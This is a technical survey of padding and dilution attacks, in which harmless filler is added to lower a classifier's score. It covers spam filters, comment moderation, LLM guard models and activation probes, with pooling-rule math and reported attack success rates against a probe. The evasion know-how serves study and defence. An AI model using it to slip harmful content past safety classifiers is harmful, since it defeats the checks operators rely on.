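# Padding and dilution attacks on classifier-based content safeguards

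## What a content classifier decides and what padding changes

A content classifier is a program that estimates whether a text belongs to a category someone wants to catch, such as spam, abuse or requests for help with a cyberattack. Email providers, newspapers with comment pages and companies that run language models use classifiers because they handle too much text for people to read. Many classifiers give a whole text a single score. Padding means adding harmless text to a harmful text without removing the harmful part. Enough padding may lower the score so far that the harmful part gets through, a concern that dates back to the spam filters of the early 2000s.

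The oldest use of content classifiers is to filter what people send to one another, such as email and comments. The best-known comment classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

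With chatbots, a classifier can also check the user's prompt or the model's response. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls these tasks prompt moderation and response moderation. In response moderation, the classifier judges the response in light of the prompt. OpenAI offers developers both options. They can submit a standalone text to its moderation models or request scores alongside a generated response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) distinguishes post-hoc safeguards, which wait for the complete prompt or response, from streaming safeguards, which work on a response as the model writes it.

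### One text, from words to action

Suppose a customer writes a 400-word review of a coffee grinder. It covers the burrs, the noise and the late delivery, and in the middle a twelve-word sentence insults the shop's owner.

The classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then converts the tokens into numbers called features. A simple filter might record only which words occur, while a neural network produces a long list of numbers for each token. The classifier uses the features to compute a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the system flags the text, which triggers some action.

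The action depends on the operator. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for an older comment system called Talk, describes a gentle approach built on Perspective. A commenter whose text scored above the default threshold of 0.8 got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a human moderator. SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter of the 2000s, marked messages that scored between its two thresholds as "unsure", and some mail programs put them in a separate folder. OpenAI's suggestions include filtering the content, sending it for review and intervening with the account that submitted it.

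Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores don't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how far human annotators agree, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a comment is toxic. A threshold is therefore meaningful only relative to the texts it was tested on. The final decision depends only on whether the score is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a review that scores 0.79 appears on the page just as one that scores 0.05 does, so an attacker only has to get the score just under 0.8 and does not have to make the review look innocent.

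### Four kinds of classifier

Word-weight filters are the simplest. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described the naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, as a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

The filter's score starts with a term that reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each word then adds a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam. The filters were trained on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users and ended up with just under 290,000 features. This kind of filter doesn't account for context, so "crook" has the same weight in an insult as in a description of a shepherd's staff.

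Fine-tuned encoders can tell those apart. An encoder is a neural network that represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the words around it. Developers take an encoder already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT, and train it further on labelled examples. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the layout of one BERT toxicity classifier, which represents each token with 768 numbers, processes them through twelve layers, condenses the result into a single vector, and ends in a layer with six outputs. A more recent classifier in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), built on the newer encoder ModernBERT, has seven outputs, including insult and threat. Its developers set the thresholds on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. The grinder review should raise the insult score, if it raises any.

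A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label the inputs or outputs of another model as safe or unsafe. The template in *ExpGuard* (2026) lists thirteen categories, from violence to misinformation, followed by the conversation and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 2, one of the models in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), gives its verdict as the first token it generates. That verdict still depends on a score, which is how strongly the model favours "unsafe" over "safe" as that token. The network's attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on the others, combines the evidence for the score, so no simple formula describes the calculation. The distinction between guard models and encoders is also becoming less clear, as *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small encoder that does a guard model's work in a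 single pass, with results competitive with models 23 to 90 times its size.

An activation probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the vectors of internal values that each layer of the model produces for every token as it processes a prompt. Probes add little cost because the main model computes its activations anyway, whereas checking every exchange with a second language model can double the cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed nearly as well as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put such probes into use in Gemini. Probes also work well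 with slower checks. When a probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range, the system can pass the prompt to a language model for another check. For moderation, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) likewise uses probes that reuse the main model's computation.

All four must turn many tokens into one verdict, using a rule called pooling. How much padding helps a text evade the classifier depends heavily on that rule.

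### Two kinds of error

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags. The harmful texts it does not flag are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags 70 of the abusive comments and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 1%. To catch more of the 30 abusive comments it missed, the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5. The classifier now flags 90 abusive comments and 495 harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 5%. Although the false positive rate is only 5%, about 85% of the 585 comments in the moderators' queue are harmless.

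Every choice of threshold involves a trade-off, because a lower one blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, as Lowd and Meek note. To compare their filters, they had to fix the false positive rate, which they set at 10%. Recall figures are incomplete without the false positive rate.

How to weigh false alarms against missed attacks depends on how the classifier will be used. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a weighted sum in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack counts less than half as much as a miss. Those weights are sensible for a service where nearly every request is harmless. But they raise the threshold, which leaves a smaller gap between it and the score of a typical harmful text. A modest fall in the score may be enough to let the text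 through.

### Padding and dilution

In the grinder review, the twelve-word insult is the harmful span, meaning the stretch of text that a reader would judge harmful on its own. The other 388 words are filler. The harmful share is the length of the harmful span divided by the length of the whole text, here 12/400, or 3%.

In an invented example, the insult scores 0.93 alone, and the full review containing it scores 0.61. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags the insult but passes the review. Dilution is this fall in the score as the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text.

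Padding a text may or may not dilute its score. A classifier that keeps only the highest score of any passage can show no dilution on a padded text. A classifier that is prone to dilution is unreliable on long texts even when nobody is trying to fool it. The angry customer, for example, may have written at length about coffee grinders without intending to evade the classifier. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) describes a more current case, in which language models that reason at length before answering produce thousands of intermediate tokens, and a harmful passage may appear anywhere among them.

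A classifier may work worse on inputs longer than those in its training data, whatever share of the text is harmful. Chen and colleagues used a control to separate this effect from dilution. They surrounded a short harmful sample with neutral material in one set of texts, and repeated the sample to the same length in another, which kept the harmful share at 100%. Recall fell in both sets, but it fell much further with neutral filler, and only that extra loss counts as dilution.

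### What the attacker has to preserve

Padding is easy for a person to notice, whereas much of the research on fooling classifiers in the 2010s studied imperceptible changes to images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that this focus on imperceptible changes gets the priorities backwards. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need a change that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. They did find attackers who can change their input freely as long as it keeps certain content or function. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can rewrite the program in any way that still lets it run. They call this a content-constrained input, a category that includes padded text.

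Audiences sometimes tolerate changes made to evade a classifier. In one example, a pirate streams a boxing match and alters the picture to get past a copyright detector, perhaps by adding a larger background around it. Viewers willingly accept the altered picture because they want to see the fight. Readers who want the content of a padded text can similarly skip the filler.

The amount of padding an attacker can use is limited because the payload still has to work on its recipient. If the shop owner gives up after two pages on burr geometry and never reaches the insult, the reviewer has failed even though the review passed the filter. A language model processes the whole text however dull it is, but it still has to pick the harmful request out of the filler and act on it. A test of a padding attack therefore has to show both that the classifier's score drops and that the model acts on the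 request.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other ways past a classifier resemble padding, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Padding leaves the harmful span unchanged, whereas disguising words alters it, for instance by misspelling a telltale term so that the filter no longer recognises it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes tests that treat word addition separately from obfuscation, substitution and interference with how a filter splits text into tokens. An attacker can combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell how much the padding contributed.

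Padding is an evasion attack, meaning that it alters the input to a finished classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, which interferes with a classifier's training. The standard example of poisoning comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which describes filling emails with ordinary words and letting the SpamBayes filter train on them as spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that it was useless.

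Spam research has blurred the distinction between padding and poisoning. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) uses "Bayesian poisoning" for adding innocent words to get a message past the filter, which is padding. It also uses the term for what happens afterward, when users mark the padded messages as spam, the filter retrains on them, and the innocent words become evidence of spam. This second effect is poisoning, even if the spammer never intended it.

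With truncation, the classifier reads only the beginning of a long text, as Perspective did without mentioning it in its published documentation. The classifier never scores harmful text beyond the cutoff, so there is no score to dilute. Truncation and dilution look the same from outside, since in both cases a long harmful text passes. They need different fixes, because a better pooling rule cannot help with words the classifier never received.

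Some long prompts target the chat model instead of the classifier. Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have shown that certain long prompts weaken those refusals. Chen and colleagues treat this as separate from their own work on whether the guard model still flags the text. The same prompt may both weaken refusals and evade the guard model. An experiment that records only whether the chat model gave a harmful answer cannot show which safeguard failed, so the relevant measurement for padding is the classifier's verdict on the text.

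## How different pooling rules respond to added harmless text

Suppose a classifier scores each token separately and flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. An attacker pads a harmful span of 50 tokens, each scoring +4, with filler tokens that each score −1. The example keeps these scores fixed to isolate the effect of the pooling rule, although real token scores vary and filler can change the scores of nearby tokens.

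In the table, sᵢ is the score of token i and m is the number of tokens in the text. The lengths include the 50 harmful tokens.

| Pooling rule | Formula | Harmful span alone | Length at which the score reaches 0 | As filler grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ sᵢ | 200 | 250 tokens | falls without limit |
| Mean | (1/m) Σ sᵢ | 4 | 250 tokens | approaches −1 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ) | 4 | about 29,700 tokens | approaches −1 |
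| Log-sum-exp | (1/r) log Σ exp(r sᵢ) | 7.9 | never | rises slowly |
| Log-sum-exp divided by length | (1/r) log [(1/m) Σ exp(r sᵢ)] | 4 | about 4,290 tokens | approaches −1 |
| Top-k mean | mean of the k highest sᵢ | 4 | never | stays at 4 |
| Maximum | highest sᵢ | 4 | never | stays at 4 |

The softmax row uses attention logits (aᵢ) of 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for filler. The log-sum-exp rows use r = 1, and the top-k row uses k = 10.

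### Sums and means

Each filler token lowers the sum by 1, so 200 of them bring it from 200 to 0, and the text, now 250 tokens long, is at the threshold. Another 750 bring the sum to −750. An attacker can get below any threshold by adding enough filler, so lowering the threshold only increases the amount needed. Naive Bayes spam filters pool this way, giving negative weights to words typical of legitimate mail.

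The mean behaves differently because it divides by length. If p is the harmful share, H the average score of the harmful tokens and F the average score of the filler, then

mean = p × H + (1 − p) × F

In the example, the mean is 5p − 1, which again reaches 0 at 250 tokens, when the harmful share is 20%. It drops to −0.75 at 1,000 tokens and −0.975 at 10,000, approaching the filler's mean, F = −1, but never falling below it. A threshold lower than F would therefore catch the padded text at any length.

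But the operator also has to keep harmless texts below the threshold. If ordinary harmless texts average about −1, as the filler does, a threshold under −1 would flag most of them. A threshold of −0.5 might be tolerable, but the padded text's mean score would still fall to that level at 500 tokens. Recalibrating a mean-pooled classifier is a lasting fix only when the filler scores higher than ordinary harmless texts.

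Activation probes often use the mean because training then takes little compute. A developer can average the activations of all the tokens in a text and train on that single vector. For a linear probe, scoring the averaged activations gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained such a probe to recognise prompts seeking information about biological weapons. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, a language model that used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. They note that mean probes do worse on long inputs, where the dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text.

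### Weighted means

A softmax-weighted mean gives some tokens more weight than others. Each token gets a number called a logit. The rule exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. If harmful tokens have a logit of 5 and filler tokens have a logit of 0, each harmful token has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a filler token. The 50 harmful tokens therefore keep at least half the weight until the attacker has added about 7,420 filler tokens, for a total of about 7,470. At that point the score is 1.5, halfway between the harmful tokens' +4 and the filler's −1, and the classifier still flags the text. The score reaches 0 only when the harmful tokens' weight has dropped to 20%, at about 29,700 tokens.

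The amount of filler an attacker needs grows exponentially with the gap between the logits, by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point. With a gap of 10, the harmful tokens would keep at least half the weight until the text was about 1.1 million tokens long. If the gap is 0, every token has the same weight, so the rule is the same as taking the mean.

The name "softmax pooling" therefore says little about how a classifier handles padding. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, studied a version that uses each item's own score, multiplied by a number α, as its logit. Their problem was to find brief sounds in audio clips when the training labels covered only whole clips, which is mathematically close to finding a harmful sentence in a long text. At α = 0 their rule is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the maximum.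 They proved that when scores lie between 0 and 1, no item out of m can have a weight above

e^α / (e^α + m − 1)

At α = 1, one item among 1,000 can have at most 0.27% of the weight, compared with 0.1% under the plain mean. In the running example, the scores +4 and −1 become probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, so a harmful token has only about twice the weight of a filler token. The harmful span no longer has most of the weight at about 150 tokens.

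Attention probes learn the weights separately from the scores. In the formula that Kramár and colleagues give, one learned vector q sets how much weight a token gets and another, v, sets what the token contributes to the score:

score = Σ exp(q·yᵢ) (v·yᵢ) / Σ exp(q·yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the processed activations of token i, and a probe with several attention heads sums one such term per head. Because q and v are separate, a token can have a low harm score and still get a large weight. If the filler in the example had logits of 5, like the harmful tokens, the rule would again be a plain mean, and the text would reach the threshold at 250 tokens.

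Training can encourage an attention-pooled classifier to put weight on harmless text. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, analyzed how several pooling rules change a sound detector during training. When a recording doesn't contain the target sound, an attention-pooled detector can reduce its error by shifting weight to moments that already score low. They found this in a recording of speech and bicycle noise with no bus in it. The detector correctly reported no bus by putting most of the weight on moments with low bus scores, even though other moments scored above the threshold. A text classifier that learned the same weighting from harmless texts could put much of its weight on filler.

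### Log-sum-exp, top-k and the maximum

Log-sum-exp exponentiates the scores, adds them up and takes the logarithm. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) lists it among the alternatives to the mean and the maximum, under the name "convex maximum operator". Since an exponential is always positive, every added token raises the total, even one with a negative score, so filler cannot hide the harmful span. But a harmless text can get a high score through length alone. An entirely harmless text of about 7,400 tokens gets 7.9, the same as the harmful span. Three harmless tokens are enough to exceed the example's threshold of 0, so an operator would have to set a much higher one and accept that scores rise towards it as texts get longer.

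*Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) uses a version that divides by the number of items before taking the logarithm. This stops the scores of long harmless texts from climbing, but it brings dilution back. In the example, the score starts at 4, reaches 0 at about 4,290 tokens and ends up near −1. A larger r makes the rule more like the maximum, so the text must be longer before the score reaches 0. At r = 2, this happens at about 172,000 tokens.

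A top-k mean averages only the k highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, apply the idea to short overlapping windows of tokens:

score = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest-scoring windows

where z̄ₜ is the mean score of the window ending at token t. Their aim was to stop a few technical terms in a harmless conversation from triggering the probe, a weakness they attribute to softmax and maximum pooling.

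In the example, with k = 10, harmful tokens take all ten places and the score stays at 4 however much filler is added. With k = 100, the 50 harmful tokens fill only half the places. The first 50 filler tokens take the rest and lower the score to 1.5, where it stays because more filler can only replace filler with the same score. The score would reach 0 only if k were 250. A classifier that took the top 10% of tokens, instead of a fixed number, would lose this protection. At 2,500 tokens, the top 10% would be the 50 harmful tokens and 200 filler tokens, and the score would be 0.

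The maximum is the simplest case, because adding scores to a list cannot lower the highest one. Kramár and colleagues use a variant called MultiMax, partly to prevent dilution. It takes the highest token score under each of several learned vectors and adds up these scores. The drawback is false alarms, because a single stray token can trigger the classifier.

### Why developers do not always use the maximum

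The maximum is also hard to train with. Training adjusts a model according to how each token's score affected the verdict, and under the maximum only the highest-scoring token affects it. McFee and colleagues point out that early in training, when the scores are close to random, each adjustment depends on an essentially random item. The mean spreads the adjustment evenly, but Wang and colleagues describe a drawback. When a recording contains the target sound, training under the mean raises the scores of all its moments, including the irrelevant ones.

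In 2018 tests with 17 vehicle and warning sounds, the mean did better on balance than the maximum. Its F1 score for labelling whole recordings was 50.0 out of 100, against 45.3 for the maximum. F1 combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. But every recording was a ten-second excerpt, so the tests could not show how much a rule dilutes the score as the input gets longer. Developers who choose a pooling rule by its accuracy on short texts will miss the same effect.

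One fix is to train a probe with a convenient pooling rule and switch to the maximum afterwards, as Kramár and colleagues do for some of their probes, but this doesn't always work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes probes fitted only to the activations at a text's last token. Scoring every token with the same probe and keeping the highest score gave worse results in all six comparisons. The largest loss was 0.10 in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe trained on all token positions might have done better, but the comparison did not include one. An operator who changes the pooling rule therefore has to test the probe again, and may have to retrain it.

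### Classifiers with no pooling step

A guard model's attention mechanism does something similar to averaging token scores, although its code has no explicit step for this. In a GPT-style model, the prediction depends on the vector at the final position, which collects information from earlier tokens through attention. Each attention head takes a softmax-weighted mean of vectors computed from those tokens, so the arithmetic of the weighted mean applies in every head of every layer.

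Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must spread out as the input grows. If the largest and smallest logits in a head differ by δ, then at the usual softmax setting no token out of n can have a weight above

e^δ / n

They also showed that δ has an upper limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. When a head's weights are nearly equal, it outputs roughly the average of everything in the text.

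A small network with a single attention head showed the effect. It was trained on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report which of ten classes that item belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, barely better than guessing.

The proof shows that enough filler must eventually dilute the harmful tokens, but the amount needed may be far too large to matter. On a computer program of about 4,000 tokens, the logit spread in Google's Gemma 2B model averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. Suppose a head used its whole spread to separate 50 harmful tokens from filler. At the average spread, the harmful tokens would keep at least half the attention weight until there were about 14,800 filler tokens. At the widest spread, the threshold would be about 130 million. A guard model with a few heads that separate harmful content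 this sharply could withstand far more filler than the average head suggests.

*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) provides a baseline in which the relevant passage gets attention in proportion to its share of the tokens. This is mean pooling, in which all logits are equal. Guard models do considerably better. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the input about 128-fold with harmless text, attention to the harmful span fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1.

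A fall in attention doesn't necessarily change the answer, either. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement giving the "secret code" for a common noun in a long text and asked small language models for the code. With random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence as filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was at least 96% accurate at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements as filler, some of which gave a different code for the same noun, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In the shorter texts where Liu could separate the effect of similar format from that of conflicting codes, statements that shared only the format did little harm.

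Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the correct statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. The model's performance hardly changed until that share fell to about 35%, then fell quickly. With a logit gap of 5, a 50-token span would keep a 35% share until the text was about 13,800 tokens long. Across five models, the share of attention predicted failure much better than length did. However, Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so could not show that the loss of attention caused the failures.

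These results make it doubtful that filler will defeat a guard model through length alone. However, they come from one artificial task in which the question repeated almost the exact words of the statement the model had to find. A guard model must detect anything unsafe, however it is worded, and the harmful passage may not stand out from the filler as strongly as a matching sentence does.

Attempts to sharpen attention on long inputs have had mixed results. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the softmax based on how spread out the weights were, but this raised accuracy with 16,384 items only from 12.4% to 14.0%. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also attributes models' difficulty in searching very large document collections to the spreading of attention. It tests two kinds of remedy: adjusting the softmax based on the size of the collection, and shortlisting documents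 so that attention is spread over fewer tokens.

### A detector that failed and recovered

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a mean-pooled activation probe by appending harmless sentences to harmful prompts. With up to two added sentences, the probe remained effective and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With four, it flagged 81% of the prompts and 19% of attacks succeeded. It flagged 30% with six and only 6% with eight, when 90% of attacks succeeded.

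The padding lowered the harm logit, the probe's raw score, from 7.86 to −3.8. The detector caught nearly all the harmful prompts at the first value and almost none at the second, so its threshold must have been between the two. Harmless prompts scored around −23.69, about 20 points below the padded harmful ones. The probe's features therefore still distinguished the two groups, but the threshold was much higher than it needed to be.

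Bosco and Srinivasan then reset the threshold to −18, which gave a false positive rate of 1% on harmless prompts. With this threshold, the same mean-pooled detector flagged every padded prompt they tested, with up to 256 added sentences. Its score levelled off, as expected when added filler brings the mean close to the filler's average score. They reported a plateau "near 0", which is hard to reconcile with the score of −3.8 at eight sentences if all the filler scored about the same, but both values are far above −18.

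Recalibration worked here because the filler scored much higher than the harmless prompts. In the running example both averaged −1, and lowering the threshold gained the operator little. The difference may arise because a language model's activations at each token also reflect the text before it. A harmless sentence may score higher after a harmful request than it would alone.

Bosco and Srinivasan still worry that an attacker could write strongly "anti-harmful" filler that scores low enough to pull the mean below the threshold of −18. By the formula for the mean, filler averaging −23.69, the same as the harmless prompts, would do this once the harmful share fell to about 18%. But it would have to score that low even right after a harmful request, and the filler in this test scored far higher.

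To remove the worry they replaced the mean with what they call a harm-weighted pool:

score = Σ softmax(τs)ᵢ sᵢ

This is the rule McFee and colleagues studied, with τ in place of α and raw scores in place of probabilities. A token's weight rises with its harm score, so filler cannot combine a low score with a large weight, as it can under learned attention. At the same 1% false positive rate, the threshold was 6, and the score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences.

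Enough filler can dilute any softmax-weighted mean with a finite τ, including the pool that Bosco and Srinivasan call "dilution-invariant by construction". In the running example with τ = 1, their pool would fall to the threshold at the same 29,700 tokens as before. Their detector resists dilution because of the large gap in scores between its highest-scoring tokens and filler. If τ were 1 and the filler scored about 0, a token scoring 57 would outweigh roughly 10²⁴ filler tokens. The same formula applied to probabilities between 0 and 1 would give much weaker protection unless τ were large.

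## Spam filters and words typical of legitimate mail

The spam filters of the early 2000s scored each message by adding up the weights of its words, and spammers soon began padding their messages with harmless words. Delio (2004), in the Wired article *Random Acts of Spamness*, reported that such gibberish was rapidly becoming common in spam. Filter developers disagreed about whether the padding worked. It turned out to depend on which words the spammer added and whose mail had trained the filter.

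### Where the weights come from

In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight depends only on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 8% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail has a weight of log(8/0.5), or about +2.8. A word that appears in 0.5% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail has a weight of log(0.5/2), or about −1.4. Two words of the second kind cancel one of the first, even if they have nothing to do with the rest of the message. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. Fifty words that always appear together in office email therefore count as fifty separate pieces of evidence that a message is legitimate.

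Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy filter, also adds up weights:

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] = Σ λᵢXᵢ

Here Xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it isn't, and λᵢ is the word's weight. In training, naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own counts, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together so that the totals match the labels as closely as possible. When Lowd and Meek trained both filters on their Hotmail messages and fixed the false positive rate at 10%, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

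The logistic regression filter was easier to fool than the naive Bayes filter. To compare them, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold, which means that added words whose weights total −1 get half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters. But the most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression, where a single word could take a typical blocked spam message almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold.

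### The dispute over random words

Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian spam filters, thought padding was mostly harmless. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Most randomly chosen words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter scored them as roughly neutral. Passages from books and news articles didn't look like spam, but they didn't help spammers either because they didn't look much like his email.

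Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, similarly argued that a spammer has to fill the message with words that one recipient's personal filter treats as legitimate, and can only try to deduce those words without access to that person's mail. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, went further and argued that random words worked only on poorly written filters and made spam easier for modern filters to identify.

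Companies' opinions about added words tended to match their products. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words defeated Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said they had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, as the developer of the Bayesian filter POPFile, but in 2004 he had tested the attack by adding random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the padded copies got through.

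That same year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a very different result. They added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used random dictionary words, and others used common English words from a list with the spammier ones removed. They tested the messages on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on public collections of mail.

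CRM114 caught every message, and adding common words made its median score more spam-like. One possible reason is that CRM114 looks at sequences of words as well as single words, so common words in an odd order may not look legitimate. SpamBayes did much worse, passing 943 of the 1,000 messages as legitimate with 100 common words added. Random dictionary words also worked, but the spammer needed about four times as many. Training SpamBayes on the original spam message helped only a little, and it still passed 735 of the messages with 100 common words.

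The result puzzled the SpamBayes developers, because their filter mostly ignores words with near-neutral scores, and they expected most common words to be near neutral. In the mailing list thread *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004) objected that the test message had only a sender and a subject line, although a real email has many more headers for a filter to use. He also objected that the training mail mixed collections from different sources. Pitt (2004), in the same thread, suspected that public collections of legitimate mail contain many more common words than one person's inbox does. Epler (2004) looked up the top English words in his own filter and found that few were more than slightly typical of legitimate mail, while some were very typical of spam.

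Meyer then repeated the experiment with common words, first with public training mail and then with his own. The table shows how many of each 1,000 padded messages SpamBayes passed as legitimate.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, common words, public mail | Meyer, common words, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
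| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

Using his own mail, Meyer tried three ways of training the filter and seven lengths of padding, for a total of 21,000 messages. SpamBayes classified none of them as legitimate, but the padding caused it to mark many as "unsure" instead of "spam". In the worst case, with 300 added words, it marked 903 of 1,000 messages "unsure".

Meyer's two tests used the same message and the same source of filler, so the difference in results came from the training mail. This mostly reconciles the two sides. Graham and Peters were right that a stranger can't easily guess which words look legitimate to one person's filter. But a filter trained on many people's mail learns words that are typical of legitimate mail, and those are much easier to guess. A provider that trains one filter for all its users, as most operators of content classifiers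 now do, loses the protection of a personal filter.

### Words chosen to look legitimate

Lowd and Meek studied filters of this shared kind and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, depending on how the spammer chose the words. The ranges in the table cover four collections of ordinary English that they took words from.

| Source of the words | Test messages sent to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
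|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | none | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Common English words | none | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words more common in ordinary English than in spam | none | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Feedback from the filter, quicker search | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Feedback from the filter, longer search | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Adding 132 of them raised a message's naive Bayes score by as much as the median blocked spam exceeded the threshold. Lowd and Meek attribute this to so many spammers adding random words that unusual words had become a sign of spam. Common English words lowered the score, but a spammer needed about a thousand of them, which made the message very long.

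Words that were common in ordinary English but relatively rare in spam were far more effective. In the best case, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for logistic regression, without any test messages. A spammer who couldn't test the filter couldn't be sure of doing so well, though, because the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other.

Without feedback, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to defeat than logistic regression. When spammers could send tens of thousands of test messages, they needed 29 words to defeat naive Bayes but only 9 to defeat logistic regression, because testing revealed the few words with very large negative weights. When Lowd and Meek trained logistic regression to prefer smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking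 the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

Whether the extra testing is worthwhile for a spammer depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. An operator can also make testing harder. Graham-Cumming recommended blocking the signals that show spammers whether a message arrived, such as delivery errors and remotely loaded images. Having the filter give random wrong answers is less promising, because the spammer can repeat each test and average the results, and the filter makes more mistakes on everyone else's mail.

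A filter's vulnerability also depends on its threshold. Lowd and Meek briefly tested a false positive rate of 5%, which requires a higher threshold than 10%, and found the filters more vulnerable.

### Retraining as a defence

Filters can learn from padded spam. The word in the earlier example appears in 0.5% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. If spammers use it so often that it appears in 4% of spam, retraining changes its weight from about −1.4 to +0.7, and adding it then makes a message look more like spam.

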